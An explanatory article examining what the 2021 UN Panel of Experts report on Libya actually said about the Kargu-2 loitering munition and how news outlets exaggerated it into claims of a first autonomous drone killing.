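# Media reaction to the UN Libya report on the Kargu-2 drone, May and June 2021

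## What the UN report said about the Kargu-2

The Kargu-2 is a small four-rotor attack drone, made by the Turkish defence company STM, that flies to a target and explodes. In March 2021, the UN's *Final report of the Panel of Experts on Libya* (2021) named it as an example of "lethal autonomous weapons systems" and linked such weapons to attacks on retreating fighters in Libya's civil war. The media coverage all stems from a few sentences in paragraphs 63 and 64 of the 548-page report. These went unnoticed until late May. Then, within about two weeks, outlets around the world reported that a "killer robot" had attacked people for the first time, or might have.

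### The war, the Panel and the drone

In 2019 and 2020 two coalitions were fighting over western Libya. The Turkish-backed Government of National Accord (GNA) held Tripoli. The armed groups around Khalifa Haftar, which the Panel calls Haftar Affiliated Forces (HAF), attacked the capital on 4 April 2019. By the end of that year the front had stalled and HAF controlled most of the airspace. Its Pantsir S-1s, truck-mounted air-defence systems from the United Arab Emirates, easily shot down the GNA's Turkish drones. Turkey, which had already supplied a jamming system, signed a military agreement with the GNA in November 2019 and then sent frigates, air-defence missiles, artillery and advisers. On 27 March 2020 the GNA's prime minister, Faiez Serraj, announced an offensive, Operation Peace Storm. GNA forces retook the western coast in April and pushed HAF away from Tripoli by early June.

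The Panel is a small group of independent investigators, six of whom signed the 2021 report. The Security Council set it up in 2011 to monitor compliance with the sanctions on Libya (an arms embargo, an asset freeze and a travel ban). It was still reporting in May 2026, according to Global Sanctions' *UN Panel of Experts presents annual Libya sanctions report* (2026). Its work on the embargo is mostly finding out who shipped which weapons to whom. Paragraphs 63 and 64 belong to a short section on how breaches of the embargo changed the course of the war. The section covers the Kargu-2 because Turkey had sent it to Libya, and how the drone chooses its targets was a side issue.

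A loitering munition is a weapon that flies over an area until it or its operator finds a target, then crashes into the target and explodes. The older Israeli Harpy, for instance, can circle for up to nine hours waiting for an enemy radar to switch on, then dives at it. *AI-Powered Autonomous Weapons Risk Geopolitical Instability and Threaten AI Research* (2024) states that such weapons typically need no human control after launch, and that governments and manufacturers are often vague about whether anyone has used the autonomous modes in combat.

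A lethal autonomous weapons system (LAWS) has no agreed legal definition. The International Committee of the Red Cross gave a usable description in an August 2021 statement, which Petra Rešlová reprints in *Libya, The Use of Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems*, a teaching case on the law of war. According to the statement, once someone activates the weapon, it selects targets and applies force without human intervention when something in its surroundings matches a stored "target profile". The user does not choose the specific target, or the exact time and place of the strike. Whether a loitering munition counts as a LAWS is disputed. The Panel did not openly take a side, and its table of abbreviations spells out both terms without defining them.

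STM's own descriptions of the drone do not establish what "autonomous" covers. *KARGU Rotary Wing Attack Drone*, a product text published by sUAS News in November 2020, lists "autonomous and manual modes" and "machine learning algorithms embedded on the platform" for use against static or moving targets. In June 2021 the technology site The Verge quoted STM using the same phrase about machine learning and giving "vehicle, person etc." as examples of targets. A sales brochure could use "autonomous" for a drone that flies a route by itself, one that keeps its camera on a target a soldier has marked on a screen, or one that searches for a target and attacks unprompted.

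STM's current product page, *KARGU*, limits full autonomy to navigation and says that the strike is "fully performed by the operator". An undated brochure, STM's *Tactical Mini UAV Systems*, has the same wording but also lists an automatic target recognition system for the Kargu and advertises a separate capability, KERKES, for flying missions without GPS or radio contact. STM says the current drone weighs 7.7 kilograms with its load, flies for about 30 minutes and can work up to 10 kilometres from its operator. Both documents describe a product on sale, so they can't show how soldiers had set up the drones that reached Libya in 2020.

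### Paragraph 63: who attacked, and with what

Paragraph 63 mentions the Kargu-2 near its end, after the frigates, howitzers and rocket launchers. The Panel writes that logistics convoys and retreating HAF were "hunted down and remotely engaged" by unmanned combat aerial vehicles (UCAVs) "or" by LAWS "such as the STM Kargu-2" and other loitering munitions. A UCAV is a larger armed drone that a remote operator normally flies. The GNA's main one was the Turkish Bayraktar TB-2.

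Because the sentence says "or", it would still be true if the TB-2s had done nearly all of the hunting. The Panel probably didn't mean that, since in paragraph 64 it switches to "and" and describes "continual harassment" from both kinds of weapon. But "such as" makes the Kargu-2 an example of a class, and at least one other member of that class, the Harpy, is on the Panel's list of weapons transferred to the GNA side in Libya. So the Panel does not attribute any particular attack to a Kargu-2. It does not say which convoy was hit, where, or who launched the drone.

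"Remotely engaged" is also an odd phrase for weapons acting by themselves. It suits a TB-2 drone, whose operator sits at a ground station. Perhaps by "remotely" the Panel only meant "from a distance".

The Panel makes its claim of autonomy in the next sentence, writing that the LAWS "were programmed to attack targets without requiring data connectivity" between operator and munition, and calls this "in effect, a true 'fire, forget and find' capability". The phrase adapts "fire and forget", the usual term for a missile that guides itself after launch to a target that someone has already chosen. Adding "find" means that the weapon also looks for the target. This is the Panel's strongest statement about the drone, and because it is in the past tense and about weapons in this war, it reads as more than a line copied from a catalogue.

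Still, the Panel's wording describes a setting or a capability. A weapon that does not require a data link may still have one, and its operator may be using it. James Vincent wrote in The Verge, in an article Rešlová reprints, that it is unclear whether the attacks took place without connectivity. Even a missing link would not prove that a drone picks its own targets, because an operator can choose the target before the link is lost. The word "find" would mean that the drone locates its own target, but it comes in the Panel's gloss, after "in effect". The Panel does not describe in this passage an observed strike in which a drone found and attacked something by itself.

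The Panel calls the Kargu-2 a lethal autonomous weapons system (LAWS) in paragraphs 63 and 64, but a "loitering munition" in the list of transfers and in the title of the annex about it. If the Panel had used "loitering munition" throughout, probably few newspapers would have picked up the passage.

The passage gives no date for any drone attack. Serraj announced the offensive on 27 March 2020, and the Panel's footnote for that date is a news item about the announcement. The convoys were hunted "subsequently", at some point in a retreat that went on until June. The only date the Panel gives for the Kargu-2 is 27 May 2020, when it identified the transfer of the drone to Libya, so the drones may have arrived earlier.

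### Paragraph 64: whose casualties

The "significant casualties" in paragraph 64 are losses of Pantsir S-1 air-defence systems, though a hurried reader will take them to mean dead soldiers. The Panel writes that UCAVs and LAWS together were proving "a highly effective combination" for defeating these systems, and continues: "These suffered significant casualties, even when used in a passive electro-optical role". "These" refers to the Pantsirs, which are named at the end of the previous sentence. Only equipment can be "used" in an electro-optical role, which here means tracking aircraft by camera with the radar off to avoid jamming. The next sentence confirms this reading, because it begins with the Pantsir threat "negated".

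"Casualties" is a strange word for lost vehicles, and crews may well have died in them, but the Panel doesn't say how many vehicles were lost or crew members killed. Within weeks, Vincent had applied the word to HAF, while Steve Trimble, in *UN: Turkish Drones Attacked Libyan Forces In Autonomous Mode* for the trade magazine Aviation Week, had correctly applied it to the Pantsirs.

Without that phrase, the two paragraphs contain no death or injury that could be credited to a Kargu-2. The Panel gave more detail about strikes it examined. For the air strike on the Tripoli military academy, it gives the date, 4 January 2020, and a toll of 30 dead students, and it annexes a GNA technical report that identifies the missile from its fragments. For the explosions at Qasr Bin Ghashir on 3 June 2020, it gives the hour and a toll of 17 dead civilians, and says its images were too coarse to identify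 the weapon. It gives no such details about the convoys in paragraph 63, which it uses to illustrate a trend in the war.

The Panel also does not claim a "first". Its phrase "new battlefield technologies" covers everything that Turkey had brought in, and "new" is relative to what had been a "low-technology conflict".

### The footnotes and annex 30

Trimble reported that a footnote attributed the Kargu-2 claim to a single confidential source. Footnote 47 reads only "Confidential source", but it comes at the end of paragraph 63, after a different sentence, which says that Turkey's Koral jamming system had neutralised HAF's drones. The note almost certainly refers to the Koral, which has no annex of its own and for which the Panel's list of transfers cites "Confidential sources". A footnote at the end of a paragraph can cover all of it, but this one probably doesn't, because the paragraph has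 another footnote in the middle and refers to annexes along the way.

The two sentences about the Kargu-2 have no footnote of their own. Footnote 43, attached to the heading of the whole section, lists the material the Panel used: confidential military sources, reporting by the UN mission in Libya, two published analyses by outside researchers, the Panel's own continuing analysis, and social media commentary. Nobody outside the Panel can tell which of these supports the sentence about programming.

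Elsewhere in the report, the Panel says it prefers verified documents and on-site inspection, seeks several independent sources where inspection is impossible, and does not use social media as evidence without corroboration. It may have met these standards for the Kargu-2, but readers cannot check this from the published text. The pandemic restricted travel, and the Panel records one trip to Libya, in late November 2020, months after the retreat. In the year to February 2021, Turkey answered three of the Panel's eleven letters and HAF answered none of four, although they were the parties best placed to describe the attacks.

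Theatrum Belli, a French website on military affairs, questioned how anyone without equipment to intercept the drones' radio traffic could assert that they were operating fully autonomously. A witness on the ground would see a quadcopter dive and explode. Zachary Kallenborn, a weapons analyst, told The Verge, "The Kargu-2 used autonomously will look exactly like a Kargu-2 used manually." Someone who had programmed the drones could know the difference, and one of the confidential military sources may have been such a person, but the Panel doesn't say so.

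The Panel cites annex 30 right after the drone's name. The annex is a one-page infographic titled "STM Kargu-2 loitering munition", among similar pages on the howitzer, the rocket launcher and other hardware. The Panel explains that these infographics give the details and evidence of the major embargo violations. Here the violation is the transfer of the drone, for which the Panel holds Turkey responsible. Annex 30 is thus evidence that the Kargu-2 was in Libya. Its physical evidence cannot show whether a person or a program chose the target, since even a perfect photograph of a wreck would not reveal that.

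For comparison, the Panel documented the shipment aboard the cargo ship Bana thoroughly. The annex on it runs to several pages and includes a fuel receipt from Tripoli port, testimony from three crew members and their photographs of howitzers on board.

### A yardstick for the coverage

- Stated: Turkey transferred the Kargu-2 to the GNA side. UCAVs "or" LAWS such as the Kargu-2 attacked convoys and retreating HAF forces. The LAWS had programming that let them attack without a data link, and together with UCAVs they were effective against the Pantsir S-1.
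- Suggested: At least one Kargu-2 attacked HAF fighters, and it did so in a mode in which it found its own target.
- Left out: The date, place and number of any Kargu-2 attacks, and who launched the drones. Any death or injury from one. Any evidence of the mode in use during a strike. Any claim that this was the first attack of its kind.

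## The first articles: the Bulletin, New Scientist and Aviation Week

The Kargu-2 passage seems to have attracted no press coverage between the report's publication in March 2021 and late May. Zachary Kallenborn then wrote about it in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, a nonprofit magazine on nuclear weapons and other dangerous technologies. David Hambling followed in New Scientist and Steve Trimble in Aviation Week. All three wrote in the headline or opening sentence that an autonomous attack "may have" occurred.

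### Why nobody noticed for two months

The obvious explanation is the report's length. The New York Times' *A.I. Drone May Have Acted on Its Own in Attacking Fighters* (2021) says that the Panel described the drone attack only "briefly" in 548 pages. The Verge's *Have autonomous robots started killing in war?* says the rest covers troop movements, weapon transfers, raids and skirmishes among many foreign and domestic factions.

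The report's length is probably only part of why the passage went unnoticed, since some people do read such reports closely. To those who follow the Libyan embargo, the Kargu-2 was one more Turkish delivery, listed as a loitering munition. The people who had spent years debating autonomous weapons at the UN would have recognised the term "lethal autonomous weapons systems" at once, but they had little reason to open a sanctions report on Libya, and the Panel had done nothing to draw attention to the term. Kallenborn was better placed than most to see why it mattered, because he studied drone warfare, terrorism and weapons of mass destruction at the University of Maryland.

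The timing may have helped the story once it was out. Middle East Eye's *AI drone may have 'hunted down' and killed soldiers in Libya* reports that the International Committee of the Red Cross called on governments in May to ban fully autonomous weapons, and quotes its president, Peter Maurer, from a briefing that month. Editors could link the drone to a debate that was more current than it had been in March.

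### Kallenborn's argument in the Bulletin

Kallenborn's article was headlined "Was a flying killer robot used in Libya? Quite possibly". A user of the Future Timeline forum reposted its opening paragraphs, in which Kallenborn makes his case about Libya.

Kallenborn begins by quoting the Panel, writing that the Kargu-2 "may have 'hunted down and remotely engaged' retreating soldiers". The Panel had written that the soldiers were hunted down by unmanned combat aerial vehicles "or" weapons such as the Kargu-2. Kallenborn left out the first option and added "may have". His wording is fair in one way, because "may" keeps some of the doubt that "or" expressed, but it changes the reason for the doubt. Readers could not tell from his sentence that the Panel thought a drone with a human operator might have carried out the same attacks.

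Kallenborn then writes that the drone can use machine-learning-based object classification to select and engage targets, and that a capability for 20 drones to work together is in development. He cites a "grim" video in which STM shows a Kargu model diving steeply at a target among a group of manikins. The AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of harms linked to AI, lists his article first in its entry on Libya, and its caption identifies the article's picture as a still from a promotional video. Kallenborn accurately writes "can", since all this is evidence of what a seller says the drone can do. As evidence about Libya, the video has the same limits as STM's brochures.

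Kallenborn then writes, in parentheses, the sentence that other outlets quoted most. "If anyone was killed in an autonomous attack", it would "likely" be the "historic first known case" of AI-based autonomous weapons being used to kill. The claim applies only if someone died and the attack that killed them was autonomous. Even then, he calls it only the first *known* case, and only for weapons based on artificial intelligence, which excludes landmines and older loitering munitions that home in on radar signals.

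Kallenborn thought that the UN report "heavily implies" that people were killed but "is not explicit on the matter". His evidence was the "significant casualties" in paragraph 64, which he correctly read as losses of Pantsir systems. He called those systems "manned", a word the Panel doesn't use there, and seems to have inferred that destroyed vehicles meant dead crews. That inference is reasonable, but the Panel credits the success against the Pantsirs to UCAVs and autonomous weapons in combination, so remotely piloted drones could have killed every crew member who died. "Heavily implies" therefore seems too strong for that text, at least as a claim about a death in an autonomous attack.

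One sentence in Kallenborn's opening is much less cautious. He writes that the Kargu-2 signifies "something perhaps even more globally significant", namely "a new chapter in autonomous weapons" in which they are "used to fight and kill human beings". He qualifies the significance with "perhaps" but does not qualify the killing. Gizmodo quoted the part about the new chapter and presented the incident as a possible turning point in warfare. A reporter could therefore quote Kallenborn accurately in either a cautious or an alarming story.

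The article's broader purpose was to get governments to agree on where the risks lie. Kallenborn sets out both sides of the dispute over a ban. Some people want one because the weapons can't tell civilians from soldiers. Others expect the weapons to make fewer mistakes than people do and to be critical against fast threats such as drone swarms. He argues that how to weigh risks against benefits depends on values, but that finding out where the risks are should be an objective matter, and that a "common risk picture" was missing.

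He sees much of the danger in object recognition. Middle East Eye quoted his example: a farmer might hold a rifle to defend his land, and a soldier might use a rake to knock over a gun turret. A system could recognise both objects perfectly and still be wrong about who is a combatant. The New York Times gave a simpler version, in which a machine confuses a farmer holding a rake with a soldier holding a gun. Better cameras and more training data might reduce that kind of recognition error, but they would not do much to stop a system from mistaking the farmer with the rifle for a combatant.

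Kallenborn also worried about plain errors. He told The Verge that current AI systems are "highly brittle", and mentioned a study in which changing a single pixel made a vision system draw a radically different conclusion. A munition that homes in on radar is safer in this respect, since a child walking down the street is not carrying a high-powered radar, but a vision system might mistake the child for a soldier. He called it an open question how often this would happen in real use. The risk of such errors is why he cared whether the Kargu-2 had used machine learning in Libya, and why he limited his claim of a "first" to AI.

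The last difficulty is proving that a drone acted autonomously. According to the summary of a later Bulletin article, "If a killer robot were used, would we know?", much of the coverage had missed how hard this would be. Kallenborn (2025), in *Verifying Who Pulled the Trigger*, returned to the problem with Libya as his example. Autonomy might be "just a setting" on a drone that soldiers otherwise fly by remote control, so inspectors cannot look for it as they would look for uranium centrifuges. He suggests examining the wreckage instead. If a recovered drone had no means of receiving commands, that would be strong evidence that it had operated autonomously. If it had no specialised AI chip, that would be strong evidence that it lacked autonomous capabilities, but finding a chip would prove little. Flight logs, recorded video and intercepted orders could also help, although military drones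 may encrypt their data or destroy themselves.

Kallenborn's 2025 proposal in effect lists the evidence that would have been needed to answer the question in his 2021 headline. The Panel published no evidence of this kind about the Kargu-2.

### Hambling in New Scientist

Hambling's article, "Drones may have attacked humans fully autonomously for the first time", appeared later in May. According to The Verge, the story reached the mainstream press through this article. The Verge described the article as careful with its caveats and said that later reports lost the nuance.

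The New Scientist headline is hedged, but it claims a first attack, whereas Kallenborn wrote of a possible first killing. An attack could have taken place even if every drone had missed. The headline is therefore closer to the UN text, which describes attacks but no deaths from a Kargu-2. But it omits the word "known" and doesn't mention artificial intelligence, so only "fully autonomously" distinguishes this drone from earlier weapons. Neither that phrase nor "first" comes from the Panel. Eleven words cannot include every qualification, but the headline was the part of the article most likely to be repeated.

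New Scientist returned to the subject on 10 June 2026 with an article about a Ukrainian test two years earlier. The Oxford Internet Institute's *Fully autonomous drones have killed human soldiers for the first time* (2026) repeats the article's headline. According to Tom's Hardware's *Ukraine used ten AI-controlled ‘Terminator’ drones to kill Russian soldiers*, Ukraine sent ten quadcopters to the front in 2024, and New Scientist's source was Alexander Kokhanovskyy, a drone maker. The 2026 headline uses "killed" where the 2021 one used "attacked", and it omits "may". Evidently New Scientist did not count Libya as an established killing by a fully autonomous drone.

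### Trimble in Aviation Week

Trimble's headline, "UN: Turkish Drones Attacked Libyan Forces In Autonomous Mode", is the least hedged of the three. He is more cautious in his first sentence, where he writes that a Turkish quadcopter in fully autonomous mode "may have" attacked retreating forces. Many readers would have seen only the headline, which attributes to the UN a more definite claim than the Panel made. "Autonomous mode" is also STM's term, not the Panel's.

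In his second sentence, he writes that "an STM Kargu-2" operated by GNA forces "hunted down and remotely engaged" Haftar's fighters. Like the Bulletin, he leaves the UCAVs out of the quotation, but he doesn't qualify the claim with "may have". He also replaces a class of weapons with a single drone and a known operator.

Trimble explains the war much better. He writes that Turkey set up a mobile air-defence bubble after Haftar's forces had pushed into GNA strongholds on the coast. With the ports safe from air strikes, the GNA could assemble the units and weapons for its breakout from Tripoli. In his account, the Kargu-2 is one item in a campaign the GNA was already winning through superior firepower. The drones particularly targeted the Pantsirs because these protected Haftar's units from the air. Trimble links the "casualties" to the Pantsirs and doesn't claim a "first".

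Trimble's warning about a single confidential source probably rests on a misread footnote, but he was right to question the sourcing. He seems to have been the only early writer who asked where the Panel got its information.

### Who broke the story

Kallenborn's article in the Bulletin was the first to cover the UN report's passage on the Kargu-2. Trimble says that the passage went unnoticed until then, and Complex's *Drone Used in Libya May Have Attacked Soldiers Without Human Control* also credits Kallenborn with having "first reported" it.

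Other outlets credited the story differently. *Deadly Drones Act Alone*, an item in the AI newsletter The Batch, says that New Scientist brought the document to light. DroneDJ's *Autonomous 'killer drone' hunted down human targets* names Aviation Week and New Scientist but not the Bulletin, although Trimble's Aviation Week article names it. The New York Times credited both the Bulletin and New Scientist. *Libya's UAV Strike Should Galvanize Efforts to Do Something About Autonomous Weapons*, a commentary from UNIDIR, the UN's disarmament research institute, also credits both and names Kallenborn and Hambling as the first to report on the strike.

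The confusion is understandable if most journalists learned of the story from New Scientist, as The Verge's account suggests. It matters mainly because the articles included different caveats. The Bulletin left open whether anyone had been killed, and Aviation Week covered the Pantsirs and the doubtful sourcing.

### The cautions that later writers could have used

News outlets quickly repeated the doubt about deaths. Axios' *The age of killer robots may have already begun* (2021) said on 29 May that it was not clear whether any soldiers had been killed. A 1 June NPR report carried by Connecticut Public (2021) quoted Kallenborn's conditional statement in full and added that the UN report does not explicitly say the weapon killed anyone. Two days later, bne IntelliNews' *Turkey ‘possibly behind world’s first battlefield killing by autonomous combat drone’* included both of his conditions,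 noting that the UN report did not establish that anyone had been killed or whether the drone was in autonomous or manual mode.

Even careful writers were sometimes imprecise. Axios replaced Kallenborn's two conditions with "if confirmed", but confirming that a drone attacked soldiers would not confirm that it killed any. Axios also wrote that the UN experts "imply they likely were" killed, which attributes Kallenborn's reading of the report to the Panel. The Batch understated the report, saying that it does not specify whether the drones attacked anyone. The Panel does say that UCAVs or autonomous weapons attacked convoys and retreating forces.

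Kallenborn, a policy fellow at George Mason University, kept repeating the caution. "We don't know if the weapon was used autonomously to attack people," he says in the university's June article *Autonomous weapons aren’t science fiction* (2021). But the article opens by describing "a drone that autonomously attacked soldiers".

Trimble's cautions got less coverage. Neither The New York Times nor Middle East Eye mentioned the Pantsirs or the question of sources. But when The New York Times quoted the Panel's sentence from paragraph 63 of the UN report, it kept the reference to UCAVs and the word "or", which Kallenborn and Trimble had both cut.

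## How later headlines went beyond the report

Between 29 May and 7 June 2021, the Kargu-2 story spread from specialist magazines to tabloids, national newspapers and broadcasters. Many of these outlets reported Kallenborn's doubt about whether anyone had died. They were less consistent about whether a drone had chosen its own target, and several left out the Panel's mention of remotely piloted drones.

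### Ten days of coverage

The story first reached general readers over the weekend of 29 and 30 May. On Saturday, Axios used "may" in its headline but opened by stating as fact that a drone able to select its own targets "attacked soldiers" in Libya. The New York Post's headline that day had no qualifier: "Killer drone 'hunted down a human target' without being told to".

On the Sunday, the conservative American site PJ Media published a commentary, *Meet the Future* (2021), and Insider published an article that survives as a repost, Upstate Drone Action's *A Rogue Killer Drone ‘Hunted Down’ a Human Target*. Insider did qualify "for the first time" with "likely". On the Monday, Lionel (2021) wrote on the defence site Military Africa that the drone had killed a man, in *World in shock as “killer drone” hunts and kill on its own*.

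By 1 June larger outlets were also covering the story. The Independent hedged in both the headline and the opening of *Military drones may have attacked humans for first time*. CNET stated the attack as fact. Slashdot's *Autonomous Drone Attacked Soldiers in Libya All on Its Own*, a forum post from that day, reproduces CNET's headline and first paragraph, which expresses doubt only about deaths ("and possibly killed"). Popular Mechanics also stated the attack as fact, with "For the First Time" in its headline.

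NPR's article of 1 June has had two headlines. The earlier one, about the "first battlefield killing", survives in the web addresses of local stations that carried the article. The current one refers to a drone "with a mind of its own". The article undercuts the earlier headline by noting that the UN report does not explicitly mention a death. But its opening, which the AI Incident Database excerpts, describes drones that can pick their own targets and kill without a remote operator, and says there were no reports of such a thing "until recently". Anyone who read only that far would have thought that such a killing had now been reported.

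The New York Times published its article on 3 June, quoting experts on both sides. It asked the UN and STM for comment, but the UN declined and STM did not respond, so nobody with direct knowledge corrected the retellings at that point. The Verge published a more sceptical article the same day, but stronger versions of the story continued to appear. On 4 June the local television station Fox 5 New York ran *Fully autonomous drone was used to ‘hunt down’ soldiers, UN says*, and on 7 June the American state-funded broadcaster Voice of America (VOA) ran *Possible First Use of AI-Armed Drones Triggers Alarm Bells*.

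The table runs roughly from the most cautious headline to the least.

| Outlet | Date (2021) | Headline | Departure from the UN text |
|---|---|---|---|
| The New York Times | 3 June | "A.I. Drone May Have Acted on Its Own in Attacking Fighters" | Takes an attack by the drone as given and doubts only its autonomy |
| Axios | 29 May | "The age of killer robots may have already begun" | No hedge in the first sentence |
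| The Independent | By 1 June | "Military drones may have attacked humans for first time without being instructed to" | Credits the UN with the "first" claim |
| VOA | 7 June | "Possible First Use of AI-Armed Drones Triggers Alarm Bells" | Adds "swarm attacks" in the body |
| NPR | 1 June | "first battlefield killing", later "with a mind of its own" | A killing, then a mind |
| Fox 5 New York | 4 June | "Fully autonomous drone was used to 'hunt down' soldiers, UN says" | Turns a programmed capability into a UN finding about use |
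| CNET, in Slashdot | 1 June | "Autonomous Drone Attacked Soldiers in Libya All on Its Own" | Cuts the piloted drones out of a quotation |
| PJ Media | 30 May | "Drone Hunts Down a Human Without Being Ordered To" | One human victim, and no orders |
| New York Post | 29 May | "Killer drone 'hunted down a human target' without being told to" | Quotation marks around words that are not the Panel's |
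| Military Africa, by Lionel | 31 May | "World in shock as 'killer drone' hunts and kill on its own" | Adds a dead soldier |

Even the hedged headlines tend to hedge the wrong claim. The Independent's "may have attacked humans for first time" leaves open whether the attack happened, but the headline ends with "UN report says", which attributes the "first" to the UN Panel. The Panel never called anything a first, and that idea came from Kallenborn and from New Scientist's headline.

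### Misquoting the Panel

The Panel wrote that "logistics convoys and retreating HAF", meaning vehicles and a fighting force, were "hunted down". The phrase "human target" does not appear in paragraphs 63 and 64. Readers of the New York Post would naturally have taken it for the UN's wording, and other writers did. PJ Media put a longer version in quotation marks, "an autonomous weaponized drone hunted down a human target", and gave the UN report as the source. Lionel attributed the same words to the Panel by name. His sentence has "last year" both before the quotation and inside it, which suggests that he pasted another journalist's sentence into his own.

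Later headlines went beyond the report partly because some writers treated it and the New Scientist article about it as one document, so press wording could be mistaken for UN findings. PJ Media described the report as "published in the New Scientist" and said Kallenborn asked questions "in the report", which he did not write. The Post Millennial, a conservative news site, quoted a description of the drone from "the report published in the New Scientist magazine and the Star".

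CNET's misquotation is harder to spot because every word in it is the Panel's. In the version that Slashdot reproduces, the convoys and retreating forces were "remotely engaged by lethal autonomous weapons systems such as the STM Kargu-2". CNET left out the words "the unmanned combat aerial vehicles or the" before "lethal", without an ellipsis, so the quotation no longer includes the possibility that unmanned combat aerial vehicles engaged them.

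The Sun Daily, a Malaysian newspaper, printed the same shortened quotation. Like CNET, it also called Haftar's side the "Haftar Armed Forces", although the Panel's abbreviation stands for Haftar Affiliated Forces. The shared error makes it very likely that the writer worked from CNET, or from a copy of it, and never opened the UN document.

Disarmament specialists also omitted the report's "or" between combat drones and autonomous weapons such as the Kargu-2. According to UNIDIR's commentary, GNA forces "used" Kargu-2 drones to strike a retreating column, and this strike was unlike the GNA's earlier ones. The Panel does not describe a particular column or strike.

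Axios replaced the word "remotely" with an ellipsis, writing "hunted down and ... engaged". The missing word might have made readers wonder whether the drone was really acting by itself. The Independent kept the "or" but ended its quotation before "and other loitering munitions". This omission matters less, though the word "other" would have shown readers that the Panel also counted the Kargu-2 as a loitering munition.

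IFLScience, a popular science site, quoted the Panel's sentence in full, including both alternatives, but still misread it. Just before the quotation, it said that unmanned combat aerial vehicles were used in the offensive and that the attack was different because "they operated without human input". This described the larger drones, which remote operators normally fly, as the autonomous ones.

### How one soldier entered the story

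The clearest case of drift starts from the Panel's sentence about convoys and retreating HAF, which mentions no individual.

The Daily Star reduced the UN report's retreating army to one man, writing that the Kargu-2 "targeted one of Haftar's soldiers while he tried to retreat", according to Upstate Drone Action's repost of Insider. Insider's own article repeated this and credited the paper. It also stated that the drone "autonomously attacked a person", leaving out the convoys and the possibility that the drone was piloted.

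A day later the man is dead. In the third retelling, Lionel writes that the drone "hunted down and killed one of Haftar's soldiers", again "while he tried to retreat". The description of the soldier is word for word Insider's, and what is new is the killing. Lionel then supplies the scene: the drone "nosedived on the human target" and exploded, killing "the unsuspecting victim". (It is hard to see how a man fleeing a battle could have been unsuspecting.)

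The scene probably grew out of a product description. PJ Media and The Post Millennial both quote a passage saying that the drone carries an explosive charge and "can be directed at a target in a kamikaze attack". The passage describes what the drone can do, but the scene presents a death as something that happened. Lionel gives no name, place or date for the death and cites no witnesses. Two days earlier, Axios had reported that it was unclear whether any soldiers had died.

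The phrase "highly effective" also changed meaning in later coverage. The Panel called a "combination" of UCAVs and autonomous weapons "highly effective" in defeating the Pantsir air-defence systems. Insider, quoting the New York Post, said the drone operated in a "highly effective" autonomous mode that needed no human controller. The Post therefore credited the autonomous mode alone with results that the Panel attributed partly to drones with human controllers. Gizmodo Australia was closer to the report because it kept the combination, but it left out the Pantsirs.

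### Programmed, or disobedient?

Many outlets wrote that the drone had acted "without being told to", or used similar words, although the Panel had described the weapon as "programmed to attack". PJ Media has "without being ordered to" and The Independent "without being instructed to". Gizmodo Australia wrote that the drone acted without its handlers' "say-so". Insider and The Sun Daily called it "rogue".

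"Rogue" ordinarily describes something that has escaped control, and The Sun Daily used it in that sense, opening with films in which robots turn on their makers and telling readers that this "has happened in real life now". But the drone's reported victims in Libya were enemies of the side using it, so if it attacked them, it did what its owners wanted. A more charitable reading of "rogue" is that nobody told the drone which person to attack. This is roughly what autonomy means in the debate about such weapons, and it would be a fair summary if the Kargu-2 did choose its own targets.

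Headlines about a drone acting without orders also leave out the person who gave the order, so nobody seems to be to blame. This makes it harder to apply one of the UN's guiding principles on autonomous weapons, that "accountability cannot be transferred to machines", which Fox 5 New York quoted at the end of its article.

### From capability to use

Voice of America's reference to "swarm attacks" can be traced through earlier coverage. Kallenborn had written that a capability for 20 Kargus to work together was in development. The Independent wrote that the drone already "has swarming capabilities" for 20. By 7 June, VOA was citing the UN report as saying that Kargu-2 drones had launched "so-called swarm attacks" on Haftar's militias. It also applied the Bulletin's remark about a "new chapter" to the swarm, although that remark was about autonomous weapons in general. Paragraphs 63 and 64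 of the UN report do not mention a swarm or give the number of drones.

Facial recognition was another addition. VOA attributed to STM the claim, made to Turkish media in 2020, that its drones could recognise faces. Reason, an American libertarian magazine, placed the technology in the attack itself with the headline *Autonomous 'Slaughterbot' Drones Reportedly Attack Libyans Using Facial Recognition Tech*. The magazine was comparing Libya with *Slaughterbots*, a seven-minute film from 2017 in which the Future of Life Institute, a campaigning organisation, imagined swarms of small drones killing selected people by their faces. The headline fits the film better than the war, because facial recognition helps to find particular individuals and the Panel was describing the harassment of whole units in retreat. Yet the body of the article quotes the UN sentence accurately, including the "or" between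 piloted drones and autonomous weapons.

Fox 5 New York's headline also went further than its article. The outlet wrote in the headline that a "fully autonomous drone was used", but in the article that the Kargu-2 "can be used autonomously or manually" and "may have" hunted soldiers. The Debrief, a science and defence site, took a drone attack as established, which is slightly more than the Panel's "or" supports, but said it was not clear whether the drone had been allowed to select its own target.

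### Casualties and dates

The Panel used "significant casualties" to describe losses of Pantsir systems, but The Verge was not the only outlet to apply the phrase to Haftar's soldiers. Gizmodo Australia wrote that the battle "resulted in 'significant casualties'", although three paragraphs earlier it had said it was unclear whether there were any. Biometric Update, a trade site on identification technology, reported a single drone "causing casualties" among retreating forces and added that nobody knew how many people were hurt or whether any had died. It assumed that people were injured, but the Panel's passage establishes neither injuries nor deaths. Complex avoided the error by quoting the sentence in which the Panel names the Pantsirs.

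Some headlines also mentioned deaths that their articles did not support. iAfrikan's *AI-powered drone deployed in Libya has possibly killed people* (2021) warns in its second paragraph that it is not clear whether the attacks caused any deaths. The word "possibly" makes the headline defensible on that point, but it has no similar qualifier for the claim that the drone acted "without any human interference".

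Fox 5 New York dated the attack to 27 March 2020, which is only the day the GNA announced its offensive. Most other outlets wrote "March 2020", which would leave at most five days for the breakout from Tripoli, the retreat and the pursuit. The retreat went on until June, so an attack in April or May is at least as plausible. The Independent wrote that the experts had noted possible use of the drone since January 2020, although the only date the Panel gives for the Kargu-2 is 27 May.

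VOA described the UN report as "issued last week", although it was three months old. Three days earlier, Fox 5 had given the correct date, 8 March. The "frenetic debate" that VOA described was a response to press coverage, but the mistake made it look like a response to a new UN finding.

The Post Millennial, citing the New York Post, said that a UN commission set up to stop autonomous weapons had shut down in 2018. This seems to garble the treaty talks in Geneva, where the United States and others had resisted a ban. Those talks had not ended, and in an August 2021 statement that Rešlová reprints, the Red Cross welcomed the UN expert group's return to work on autonomous weapons.

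### The claim in later reference works

Later writers look for examples in databases and surveys, since news articles get forgotten. The AI Incident Database files the story as incident 121 under the title "Autonomous Kargu-2 Drone Allegedly Remotely Used to Hunt down Libyan Soldiers", which appears above its copy of the iAfrikan article. "Allegedly" is a sensible addition, but the title changes "remotely engaged" to "remotely used". If somebody was using the drone remotely to hunt soldiers, that is a reason to doubt it was acting autonomously. The title combines two possibilities that the Panel separated with "or".

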